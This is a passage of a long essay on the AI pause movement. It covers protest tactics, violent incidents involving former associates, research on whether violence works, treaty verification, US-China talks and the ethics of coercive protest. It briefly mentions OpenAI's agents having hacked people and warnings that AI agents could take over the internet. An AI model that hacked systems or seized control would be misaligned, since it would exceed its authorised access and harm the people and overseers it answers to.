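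Attention also helps AI campaigners more than climate campaigners, because most Americans want AI to slow down but hardly any vote on it. A blockade that made people think about AI more often without changing their views could therefore help, even if they disliked the protesters. But people would have to hear about it. Just Stop Oil got attention by delaying thousands of drivers, while Stop AI has mostly inconvenienced receptionists and security guards. Still, onlookers may forgive blocking an AI company's door more easily because its connection to AI is obvious.

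The radical-flank effect could be weaker for AI because it requires people to tell the groups apart. Participants in the experiments read clear descriptions of two separate groups, and Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades. PauseAI and Stop AI are obscure, have similar names and recruit from the same circles. A voter who hears that AI protesters have chained a door shut probably won't think better of PauseAI by comparison, because she won't know it is a different group. PauseAI is therefore sensible to keep strictly separate from Stop AI, though neither group has much control over how closely people read the news.

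Social Change Lab or somebody else could test this cheaply by repeating the M25 survey before and after a planned AI blockade. A local protest by a few dozen people would probably be too small to have a detectable effect in a national sample, so researchers would need to survey people who had seen coverage of it.

### A threat and an attack

Violence here means injuring people, threatening to injure them or carrying out attacks that endanger them. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI advocates it, but police have investigated two men who had been in contact with at least one of the groups.

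On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after receiving information that a man formerly associated with Stop AI wanted to hurt its employees. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that the security team saw no sign of "active threat activity". According to Techdirt, Stop AI identified the man as Kirchner the next day.

Stop AI said he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and that he had made statements renouncing non-violence. It had expelled him and told the police it was worried. When members found his home unlocked and empty on the morning of the 21st, they also alerted the AI companies. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, but callers to the police that day said he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He was still missing in April 2026, and nobody has established what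 he intended.

In the second incident, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco in the early hours of 10 April 2026, setting fire to an exterior gate. Less than an hour later he allegedly tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Federal prosecutors allege that he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He faces federal charges over the attack and state charges that include two counts of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty.

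Within days, his lawyers said he had been having "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July, his attorney said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court has yet decided what he did or why.

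PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, and PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. When he asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, Stop AI told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

The attack hurt campaigners almost immediately. Elmore was flying to Washington that week for a demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed she had to answer questions about the firebombing. The US attorney in San Francisco said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the attacker wanted to change public policy.

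### Whether violence works

Violence is wrong for reasons that don't depend on its results. But someone who believes billions of lives are at stake may think those reasons can be outweighed, so the evidence on its results matters too.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. White voters in counties near non-violent protests became more likely to vote Democratic, raising the party's presidential vote share by an estimated 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. When protesters started violence, newspapers wrote more about crime and riots and less about civil rights.

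To estimate the effect of violence on votes, Wasow used rain, as Madestam and colleagues had done for the Tea Party's rallies. Riots broke out in more than a hundred cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but they were less likely where it rained. Wasow estimated that the riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 percentage points. Richard Nixon won that November by less than one point, so even a shift of 1.5 points among white voters could have decided the election.

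The range is wide, and rain in one week of one year is weak evidence for a claim about who became president. By contrast, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot. Both cases involved large numbers of people reacting to a visible injustice, whereas a lone attacker who tries to kill a company head is more like a terrorist than a rioter.

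In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He identified 42 policy goals among them, of which they had achieved three, or 7%. Groups that mostly attacked civilians did worst. Abrahms thinks this is because people judge a group's aims by what it does. If it kills civilians, they conclude that it wants to destroy their society and see no point in offering concessions.

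Many of those groups wanted things no government would have granted anyone, so the 7% figure may partly reflect their goals. Robert Pape, another political scientist, thought that suicide campaigns in the 1980s and 1990s won at least partial concessions about half the time, mostly from democracies occupying foreign territory. An AI company developing its product in its own country is in a different position.

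If Abrahms is right about how people judge a group's aims, violence would particularly damage this movement, because its central claim is that it wants to keep people alive. A bystander who sees an activist try to kill somebody has good reason to doubt that claim, and may then also doubt what other activists say about AI.

Gamson's study is the hardest to reconcile with the view that violence fails. Eight of his 53 groups used violence, and six of them won new advantages. Another seven suffered violence without fighting back, and none of them won anything. But Gamson didn't think violence had caused the successes. The groups that fought were mostly large and confident and already had other means of pressure, such as strikes, and much of the violence grew out of clashes with police or strike-breakers. With so few cases, two or three different outcomes would also have changed the results a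 great deal. Nothing in his results suggests that a small, unpopular group could succeed by attacking individuals.

Yudkowsky points out that an attack on one company would leave the others running. The same is true of an attack on an executive, and even the victim's own company would carry on, probably with more guards and more public sympathy.

### The 3.5 percent rule

Activists often cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

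Chenoweth and Stephan attribute most of the difference to the number of participants. The average non-violent campaign had about 200,000, four times as many as the average violent one, because old people, parents and cautious people can join a march or a strike but rarely join an armed group. Soldiers and police are also more likely to have friends or relatives in a large and varied crowd, and may then refuse to attack it.

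Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, a finding that became known as the 3.5% rule. In Britain, 3.5% would be about 2.4 million people, or 2,400 times the highest count of PauseAI UK's largest march. In the United States, it would be about 12 million. The million people in Central Park in 1982 were less than 0.5% of Americans.

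In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth warned against taking the 3.5% rule too literally. By then, two uprisings had passed the threshold and failed, one in Brunei in 1962 and one in Bahrain that began in 2011. Few campaigns have ever reached 3.5%, and most of those that won had fewer people. None of the campaigns had been aiming for that number, and one that fills the streets for a day without building anything else might achieve little. Chenoweth also found that success had become rarer. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of non-violent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded.

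Even without these cautions, the rule would be a poor guide for AI campaigners. A dictator falls when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying him. A campaign to change policy in a democracy isn't trying to make the police disobey, and the government it wants to influence usually stays in office. Such a campaign can win with far fewer people, as the opponents of GM crops did. It can also fail despite enormous support, because voters who agree with it may still choose a government for other reasons.

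The comparison between violent and non-violent campaigns carries over a little better, since sympathetic onlookers matter in both settings. But some rebels take up arms because peaceful protest looks hopeless, so the violent campaigns may have faced tougher opponents from the start. The data also leave out campaigns that never attracted at least a thousand people, a threshold that would probably exclude most AI protest groups.

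### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the movement, thinks its rhetoric is partly to blame for the attack on Altman's home. She told Goldman that when prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if it drives someone to "extreme action". She acknowledges that Elmore has never advocated violence, but she worries that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can draw their own conclusions.

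This is plausible. According to the federal complaint, Moreno-Gama had written about "our impending extinction", and he had posted on PauseAI's server that "it's time to actually act". Someone who is sure that a few named people are about to kill his family may come to see attacking those people as self-defence. But a person in a mental health crisis can fixate on almost any frightening idea, and without the AI debate he might have fixated on another.

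In 2014 the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe reported experimental evidence that mildly violent metaphors, such as politicians promising to "fight" for people, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities but had little effect on most others. This suggests that a movement should be careful with words like "war" and "enemy". Kalmoe didn't directly test literal warnings that a technology might kill people, and supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it.

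Campaigners can say in partial defence that very few people who hear the extinction argument threaten or commit violence. Tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI UK in September 2026 alone, and many more have heard the argument, but only two incidents this serious have drawn wide attention, the threat in November and the attack in April. Still, one attack can kill people, so a very low rate of violence isn't enough to dismiss the problem.

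A better defence is that the warning may be true. If AI does threaten everyone, people need to know, and keeping quiet to reduce a much smaller risk would leave them in danger. Altman and Amodei also gave the warning when they signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, so critics who want the warnings to stop would have to silence the companies as well as campaigners.

Believing that AI could cause human extinction doesn't make violence reasonable, because high stakes add as much weight to the chance of doing harm as to the chance of helping. Suppose an attack had a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing about a pause and a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing one by discrediting the people campaigning for it. The attack would be ten times as likely to prevent a pause as to bring one about, however high the stakes. These numbers are invented, but the evidence on terrorism suggests that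 harm is the more likely result.

Campaigners can warn that extinction is possible without saying that it is certain or that nothing lawful can prevent it. Criticising a company's decisions is safer than presenting its head as a murderer. PauseAI US turns away signs with images of blood and bans figurative language that someone could take as a threat. Stop AI was less careful after Kirchner disappeared. On a day when OpenAI's staff were frightened, it ended its public statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader found that "really inappropriate".

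Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman it is easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He recommends engaging with AI's critics, because people whose concerns are met only with contempt may become resentful and, in a few cases, violent. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence in the 19th century after their complaints about new machinery were ignored. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly thinks non-violent organising can "give people something other than violence to do".

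Nobody has tested whether membership of a protest group makes a frightened person more or less likely to become violent. But the two cases suggest that how well the other members know the person matters. Stop AI's members knew Kirchner personally, noticed that he had changed, and warned the police and the companies. Moreno-Gama was known only through two online forums. Stop AI's threat of a ban kept talk of violence off its forum, but after he stopped posting, nobody there could know what he was planning.

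## From one country's decision to a worldwide halt

A campaign could win everything it wants in one country and still not stop frontier AI. If Parliament passed Alex Sobel's ban on superintelligence, Google could move DeepMind's frontier work from London to California. An American halt would do much more, because the leading companies are American, but Amodei puts Chinese companies only about 6–12 months behind. At their present pace, they would reach today's American level within a year and could then pass it. They might take longer if, as Americans allege, they have been copying American models, because there would be no better ones to copy.

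Companies can also move their computing abroad without relocating. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in overseas data centres, a practice the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An American company that couldn't train at home might try the same, unless the law also covered what it did abroad.

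For these reasons, PauseAI doesn't expect a halt in one country to work. It has proposed a shortcut through the chip supply chain, which could give a small country unusual power because ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, is Dutch. But if the Netherlands banned new sales, chipmakers would still have their existing machines and AI companies their existing chips. The ban would slow the industry's growth, but training would continue for years, and the US government would press hard to have the ban lifted.

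### What a treaty would need

Da Rui and Fournes want a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable systems, with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. They think this requires five conditions.

| Condition | Who would supply it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public mandate so visible that leaders gain by signing | A movement | Most Americans want AI to slow down, but few vote on it |
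| 2. Enough agreement among experts and officials that pausing is responsible | Experts and policy groups | Even people who accept the danger disagree |
| 3. Enough political will in several major powers to make refusing unattractive | A movement, according to PauseAI | The United States and China are talking, but not about a halt |
| 4. A technical and legal framework ready to use | Policy groups and engineers | Draft treaties exist, but some methods of checking are unproven |
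| 5. The capacity to turn a trigger event into political action | A movement | September's warnings brought many sign-ups but few marchers |

PauseAI's claim that it can supply the third condition is the hardest to believe, because one of the governments it needs, China's, doesn't answer to voters. Da Rui and Fournes also say that some government has to convene the talks, as Britain did for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A strong British movement could plausibly get Britain to host negotiations, especially with Britain leading the G20 in 2027. That would be useful, but much less so than getting the American and Chinese governments to want a pause.

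If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance, there would be about a 3% chance that all of them held. But they aren't independent. A bad enough accident could produce public support, expert agreement and political will together, so the real chance could be much higher. It could also be lower, because the third condition probably has much less than an even chance.

### Bargaining abroad with voters at home

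The political scientist Robert Putnam explained how domestic pressure affects negotiations in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A leader who wants a treaty plays a "two-level game", bargaining with a foreign government while needing approval at home. Putnam called the range of deals that could win approval at home a "win-set". A treaty is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

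Suppose the United States and China have agreed on every term of a joint pause except how many of its chip export restrictions the United States will lift in return. To use invented numbers, China's leaders need at least 40% of them lifted, but the US Senate would approve no more than 30%, so there is no deal. Then a mass movement convinces senators that voters badly want a pause, and the Senate's limit rises to 70%. Any deal between 40% and 70% is now possible, and the president has a political reason to look for one.

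But Chinese diplomats read American polls too, and they will hold out for something close to 70%. If the Senate's limit had risen only to 45%, the president could have told them truthfully that he could go no further. Pressure at home can therefore make a deal possible but also lead the president to concede more. His position would be weakest if voters forced him to halt American development whatever China did, because China would then get the American halt without conceding anything. Voters who demanded a joint halt with strict inspections would strengthen his position, although China might reject any deal that met their demands if they were too strict.

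At present the movement needn't worry much about weakening Donald Trump's bargaining position, because he isn't trying to negotiate a pause.

Putnam also showed that foreign demands can help one side of an argument at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, and West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. Putnam argued that people in each government already wanted the policy their government promised but couldn't have pushed it through without pressure from abroad. An American offer of a joint pause might similarly help Chinese officials who already worry about losing control of AI, if they have any influence.

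### Whether Chinese leaders want to race

The usual objection to a pause is that if the West stopped, China would win. This assumes that Chinese leaders are determined to race. Da Rui and Fournes think American hawks have helped make this true by using fear of China to justify racing, which gives China a reason to respond. They also point out that a Communist Party plenum in 2024 called for systems to oversee AI safety. In 2025 a revised Chinese governance framework added loss of control to the risks it covers, along with misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, have signed international statements about catastrophic risk.

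These documents show that Chinese officials know about the danger, but not what the government would give up to avoid it. Da Rui and Fournes also mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026. It also reported a consensus in China that further American controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. China seems to be regulating AI and competing at the same time.

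During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had made clear which incidents would count.

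Before the two sides met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said American companies needed to keep their lead.

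These agreements would not stop a training run. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The groups might also give officials a starting point if a disaster made both governments want a treaty.

The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to talk in May, before OpenAI's agents hacked anyone and before Coxon resigned, so the public warnings don't explain why the talks happened. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that September's agreement followed weeks of growing calls for regulation. The warnings may have made the incident channel more attractive.

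In public, Trump sounded keener to race than Xi. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But Xi gives up nothing by supporting human control, and a country that is behind has an interest in slowing down the country ahead of it. He might not support a freeze that kept China in second place.

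### Whether public pressure can work in China

PauseAI's usual methods would achieve little in China. Citizens can't vote Xi out, and police would quickly break up a march by an independent campaign group. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left up a lot of harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action, which is what PauseAI exists to produce.

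Protesters in China sometimes win. In July 2013, officials in the southern city of Jiangmen cancelled a planned uranium-processing plant after hundreds of people marched against it. In November 2022, people in many cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and the government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks, though the fast spread of the virus and the lockdowns' harm to the economy may also have influenced that decision. These protesters were angry about something that affected their own town or daily lives. Superintelligence doesn't yet affect people that directly, but unemployment caused by AI could.

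Da Rui and Fournes want to build groups and partnerships across Asia, and to publicise evidence that people in key countries would rather their governments cooperated than gambled. They say the Chinese public is optimistic about AI in general but very worried about particular catastrophes. Because people in China can't protest freely, persuading the government looks more promising than forcing a decision, probably through scientists such as Yao whom officials already respect. Soviet citizens couldn't protest freely either, yet Gorbachev took up some of the Western peace movement's ideas. But he was an unusual leader, and campaigners can't count on another like him.

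### Whether anyone could check

A large training run is hard to hide. Take one that uses 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply. In training, an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run therefore needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

With 30,000 chips, the run takes about three months and draws roughly 40 megawatts, about as much power as 30,000 American homes use. Inspectors could find such a site from its power supply and cooling equipment, and compare its chips with sales records. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take eight years.

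Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount needed had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the amount would fall 64-fold, and 1,000 chips could match the original run in about six weeks. A long pause would therefore have to keep lowering its limits or restrict research as well as chips, and research would be much harder for inspectors to monitor.

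josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, surveys methods that one country could use alone as well as methods that need the other's cooperation. A researcher at MIRI who presents a treaty proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* accepts that some verification methods may not be feasible. He still thinks governments should pursue a treaty quickly.

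Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Inspections could be imperfect, but they would have to catch a cheat before it gained a decisive lead. If cheating took six months to produce that lead and inspectors noticed within two, the other side would have four months to respond. A treaty without inspections can fail badly. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons that had no inspection system, then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

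A joint halt to the largest training runs looks verifiable if both countries let inspectors in, but neither has offered to.

### Whether a conditional demand solves the problem

PauseAI's main answer to the objection that a pause would mean surrendering to China is that it asks for a binding treaty, never a unilateral pause. This answers the objection, because the West wouldn't stop if China refused. But then nobody would stop, so the campaign gives a veto to whichever major power least wants a pause.

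Dario Amodei now accepts part of this position. On 6 December 2026, less than a week after calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, he said the United States should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He estimated that a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

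Amodei thinks a global slowdown is more realistic. In his scenario, democracies would introduce controls at home and use security measures and export restrictions to hold China back, while China would limit its own AI because of the threat it posed to the Communist Party. Chip controls give the United States some room to slow down. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own. But the controls also give China a reason to distrust American talk of cooperation. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the November summit. The United States could offer chips in exchange for inspections, but every chip it sold would make cheating a little easier.

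Someone has to move first, and the American lead would allow a small first move. If American companies paused for three months and offered to extend the pause if China joined, they would use up between a quarter and a half of a 6–12-month lead. President Kennedy made a similar offer in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a treaty the next month. Both superpowers had recently finished large series of tests, though, so neither was giving up much by waiting.

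*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes a halt that depends on danger instead of on what a rival does. Countries would sign now but stop only when AI came too close to escaping human control. That should make the treaty easier to sign. But governments would have to agree that AI had come that close, and the company closest to the limit would have the most to lose by admitting it.

### Time needed and time available

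Even a treaty that everyone eventually wants could come too late.

| Campaign | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | Food scare, 1996 | Moratorium, 1999 | 3 years |
| Britain's Climate Change Act | "Big Ask" launch, 2005 | Law, 2008 | 3½ years |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Alarm over fallout, 1954 | Treaty, 1963 | 9 years |
| Nuclear freeze | Forsberg's proposal, 1980 | Halt to American tests, 1992 | 12 years |
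| German nuclear power | Mass protests, mid-1970s | Decision to close all reactors, 2011 | About 36 years |

The two quickest results needed only one country or the European Union to act. Treaties between rivals usually take longer. The START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

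Da Rui and Fournes aim to reach critical mass in two to three years, or by about mid-2029 at the latest. If Amodei was right in September 2026 that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, a movement ready in 2029 will miss the first serious danger. Hubinger and Soares gave their odds of extinction over a decade, which leaves more time. If a catastrophe is going to happen within ten years and is equally likely in each year, a treaty that takes three years would come too late in 30% of cases, and one that takes nine years in 90%. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would put more of the risk in the early years.

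Campaigners can reply that negotiations go quickly once governments want an agreement. After years of failed talks, the 1963 negotiators reached one in Moscow in less than two weeks. A national law or a slowdown by the companies could also give governments more time to negotiate a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes add that delay will make it harder for governments to act against AI companies, because governments are building those companies' products into public services and defence.

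These are good reasons to start now and to draft a treaty in advance. They are weaker reasons to expect success, because the Moscow talks began only nine months after Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war over Cuba, and campaigners can't control when a similar crisis happens.

### Winning the wrong pause

The 1963 treaty also shows how a campaign can lose momentum after a partial win. People had mostly feared radioactive fallout, and the treaty dealt with that by moving tests underground. The public worried less, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. An AI treaty that banned only the release of dangerous models could have the same effect, because companies would keep building them in private, where the public would see less to fear.

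Murray Edelman, another political scientist, argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that many laws mainly reassure the public, while well-organised interests keep what they want. AI companies will have lawyers present when officials define a "frontier" system, and most voters will never read the definition. PauseAI planned to hire a policy director to make its demands more rigorous, but only if its funding grew. Until it has people who can distinguish a strong law from an empty one, it will depend on groups such as MIRI and ControlAI to tell its supporters when they have really won.

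Even a real pause could end badly. Suppose it banned large training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips, and the number of chips doubled each year. When the pause ended, companies would have four times as much computing power as before, two years of unused ideas and a strong incentive to catch up. They might develop several generations of models in a few months, leaving much less time to find problems in each one. The pause would be worth having only if the progress safety researchers made during those two years outweighed the harm from the rush.

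A better treaty would limit chips as well, raise the limits in stages, and state what must be true before development resumes. A commenter on *Is Pausing AI Possible?* doubts that AI alignment has a well-defined end point, and thinks any argument for a pause should include conditions for resuming. PauseAI's own condition, that people know how to build AI safely and under democratic control, isn't a test an inspector could apply. Without an agreed test, the pause will probably end when a major power loses patience.

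Holly Elmore is more optimistic. In *Pause World*, she imagines international oversight in which people ask how much AI they should build instead of how much they can, and she thinks even a treaty between the United States and China alone would be a strong base for a wider pause. Da Rui and Fournes believe a lasting movement would help here too, by making it politically damaging to break a treaty. Mass movements have rarely backed arms inspectors, so there is little evidence either way. But if the movement stopped campaigning once a treaty was signed, only the AI companies would still be lobbying over the details.

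## When forcing a decision is legitimate

A movement strong enough to bring about a worldwide halt would change the lives of billions of people who had never heard its arguments, and it might have no right to do so. Philosophers have mostly discussed such questions using the example of protesters who break the law. *Protest, Law, Repression, and the Limits of Disobedience* (2026) criticizes this work for playing down strikes, boycotts and mass marches, which are usually lawful. AI campaigners rely mainly on lawful methods, but the work on lawbreaking is still useful because much of it concerns when people may pressure their fellow citizens instead of convincing them.

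### Rawls, King, Niebuhr and Aitchison

*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from the philosopher's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, allows protesters to break the law but not to force anyone. Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Protesters use it to tell the majority that it is violating principles of justice it already accepts. Their act may warn people, but "it is not itself a threat". They act openly and accept the legal consequences, partly to prove they are sincere.

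Rawls also says that civil disobedience should respond to a serious and clear injustice, such as denying a minority the vote, and only after normal political appeals have failed. When many groups have an equally good case, and serious disorder would follow if they all broke the law, they should hold back and coordinate. He wrote for a society that is already nearly just, and he accepted that more militant action is sometimes justified elsewhere. A common objection, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, is that he defines civil disobedience so narrowly that most acts that fit the definition are bound to be justifiable.

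Extinction risk fits Rawls's theory of civil disobedience badly. He thought protesters should normally leave questions that depend on speculative beliefs and a mass of statistics, such as whether a tax is fair, to the political process rather than break the law over them. Whether superintelligence would kill everyone is at least as speculative as whether a tax is fair.

In April 1963, Martin Luther King replied to white clergymen who had called the Birmingham protests "unwise and untimely". His *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (King, 1963) agrees that negotiation is better than conflict, but says the city's leaders had refused to negotiate in good faith. Direct action was meant to create a crisis that would force them to negotiate.

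King says a campaign should establish the facts, try to negotiate, and prepare its members before it takes direct action. In Birmingham, campaigners suspended their demonstrations after merchants promised to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores, but most of the signs stayed up. The campaigners then held workshops in which they asked one another whether they could take blows without hitting back. To force the merchants to act, they planned their protests for Easter, when a boycott would hurt the stores most. They postponed twice because of a mayoral election, so that nobody could use the protests to confuse voters. Like Rawls, King thought anyone who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and accept the penalty.

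King's letter cites the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's idea that groups tend to behave less morally than individuals. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), Niebuhr argued that politics always mixes argument with coercion. Religion & Liberty Online's *Coercing charity* reprints his example of inheritance tax, where nobody can know how many rich people accept a higher rate because they think it is good policy and how many because the state makes them pay. Niebuhr thought non-violent resistance was coercive too. Gandhi's boycott of British cotton hurt the families of mill workers in Lancashire, who had no say in how Britain ruled India. Niebuhr still preferred non-violence because it usually causes less resentment and leaves more room for a settlement. A critic in Modern Age objects that this makes the choice between violence and non-violence merely practical. The objection is fair, since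 Niebuhr himself wrote that the distinction wasn't absolute.

The political theorist Guy Aitchison gives the fullest defence of forcing in *Domination and Disobedience* (2018). He argues that coercive protest can be legitimate even in a democracy if it opposes domination that is both intense and entrenched. Domination is intense when someone uses unchecked power to do serious harm. It is entrenched when that power also distorts public debate so badly that people can't rely on argument to end it. Coercion can then stand in for a vote, as when undocumented migrants obstruct deportations, or offset the influence of private wealth, as when activists occupy land to stop an oil pipeline. In a companion paper, *Coercion, Resistance and the Radical Side of Non-Violent Action* (2018), Aitchison questions Gandhi's belief that non-violence works only by converting opponents.

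### An argument for forcing a halt

The case for forcing a halt to frontier AI needs four premises:

1. AI companies are exposing everyone to a grave risk of death.
2. The people at risk haven't agreed to it.
3. Ordinary politics is too slow to stop the companies, or too much under their influence.
4. The pressure is in proportion to the danger.

If all four are true, campaigners may force companies or governments to stop without persuading them first.

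Experts disagree widely about how serious the risk is. New Humanist's *he who fights monsters and ai* cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligence, if built, would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, puts the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% if governments don't regulate AI strongly.

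Even the lower figure is very high by the standards of other industries. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industry shouldn't expose a member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year. Spread evenly over a century, 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times that limit. If only a fifth of the 5% were extinction and the rest disempowerment, the risk of death would be at the limit. Hinton's estimate is more than 30 times the limit. But safety regulators usually have accident records and engineering tests, while these numbers are informed guesses. They are good enough to justify demanding that companies prove their systems safe, but are a weaker basis for overriding people who have seen the same evidence and disagree.

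The premise about consent looks stronger. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. It also quotes Sam Altman, who in 2016 talked about letting people around the world elect representatives to a governance board. He said that if he weren't involved himself, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" *The Right to AI* (2025) makes the same point, drawing on theories of democracy in which people affected by a decision should have a say in it. It mostly discusses systems that influence loans, university admissions and political news, and the argument is much stronger for a system that might kill everyone.

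A commenter on the mathematician Olle Haggstrom's blog argues that leaders made most decisions in history without anyone's consent. The commenter would also accept a 1% risk of extinction for a 99% chance that everyone lives well for a thousand years. That history is a poor excuse, since people objected to many of those decisions for good reason. But the commenter's willingness to gamble shows that consent can't mean unanimous agreement. If it did, one person's refusal could stop any new power station. It could also stop a pause in AI development, because someone with cancer might refuse to wait longer for treatments that AI could help find.

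A more reasonable requirement is that a public body answerable to the people at risk should decide whether the work goes ahead. That would justify forcing governments to decide, but not necessarily forcing them to choose a halt. According to Aitchison, the legal scholar Daniel Markovits takes a similar view of protest in general, holding that protesters may force a society to reconsider an issue but not dictate the result. Aitchison thinks this is naive when one side has far more power. He says campaigners won the public argument over cutting fossil-fuel emissions long ago, but the industry's influence has helped to block the necessary policies.

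Most of the people at risk also have no vote in the United States, where the leading companies are based. Aitchison's argument about people without a vote concerns those living under a state's power, but it extends naturally to anyone the state allows companies to endanger. A German or a Nigerian therefore has a stronger justification for pressuring an American company than a Californian does.

The claim that ordinary politics has failed was easier to defend in 2024, when California's governor vetoed a fairly mild AI safety bill. He signed another one a year later. By late 2026 Congress and Parliament both had bills on frontier AI before them, and dozens of towns had restricted data centres. The courts are another lawful route, and in November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier development (Nagle 2026, *Just the Docs*). Campaigners can hardly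 claim that these efforts have failed while they are still under way.

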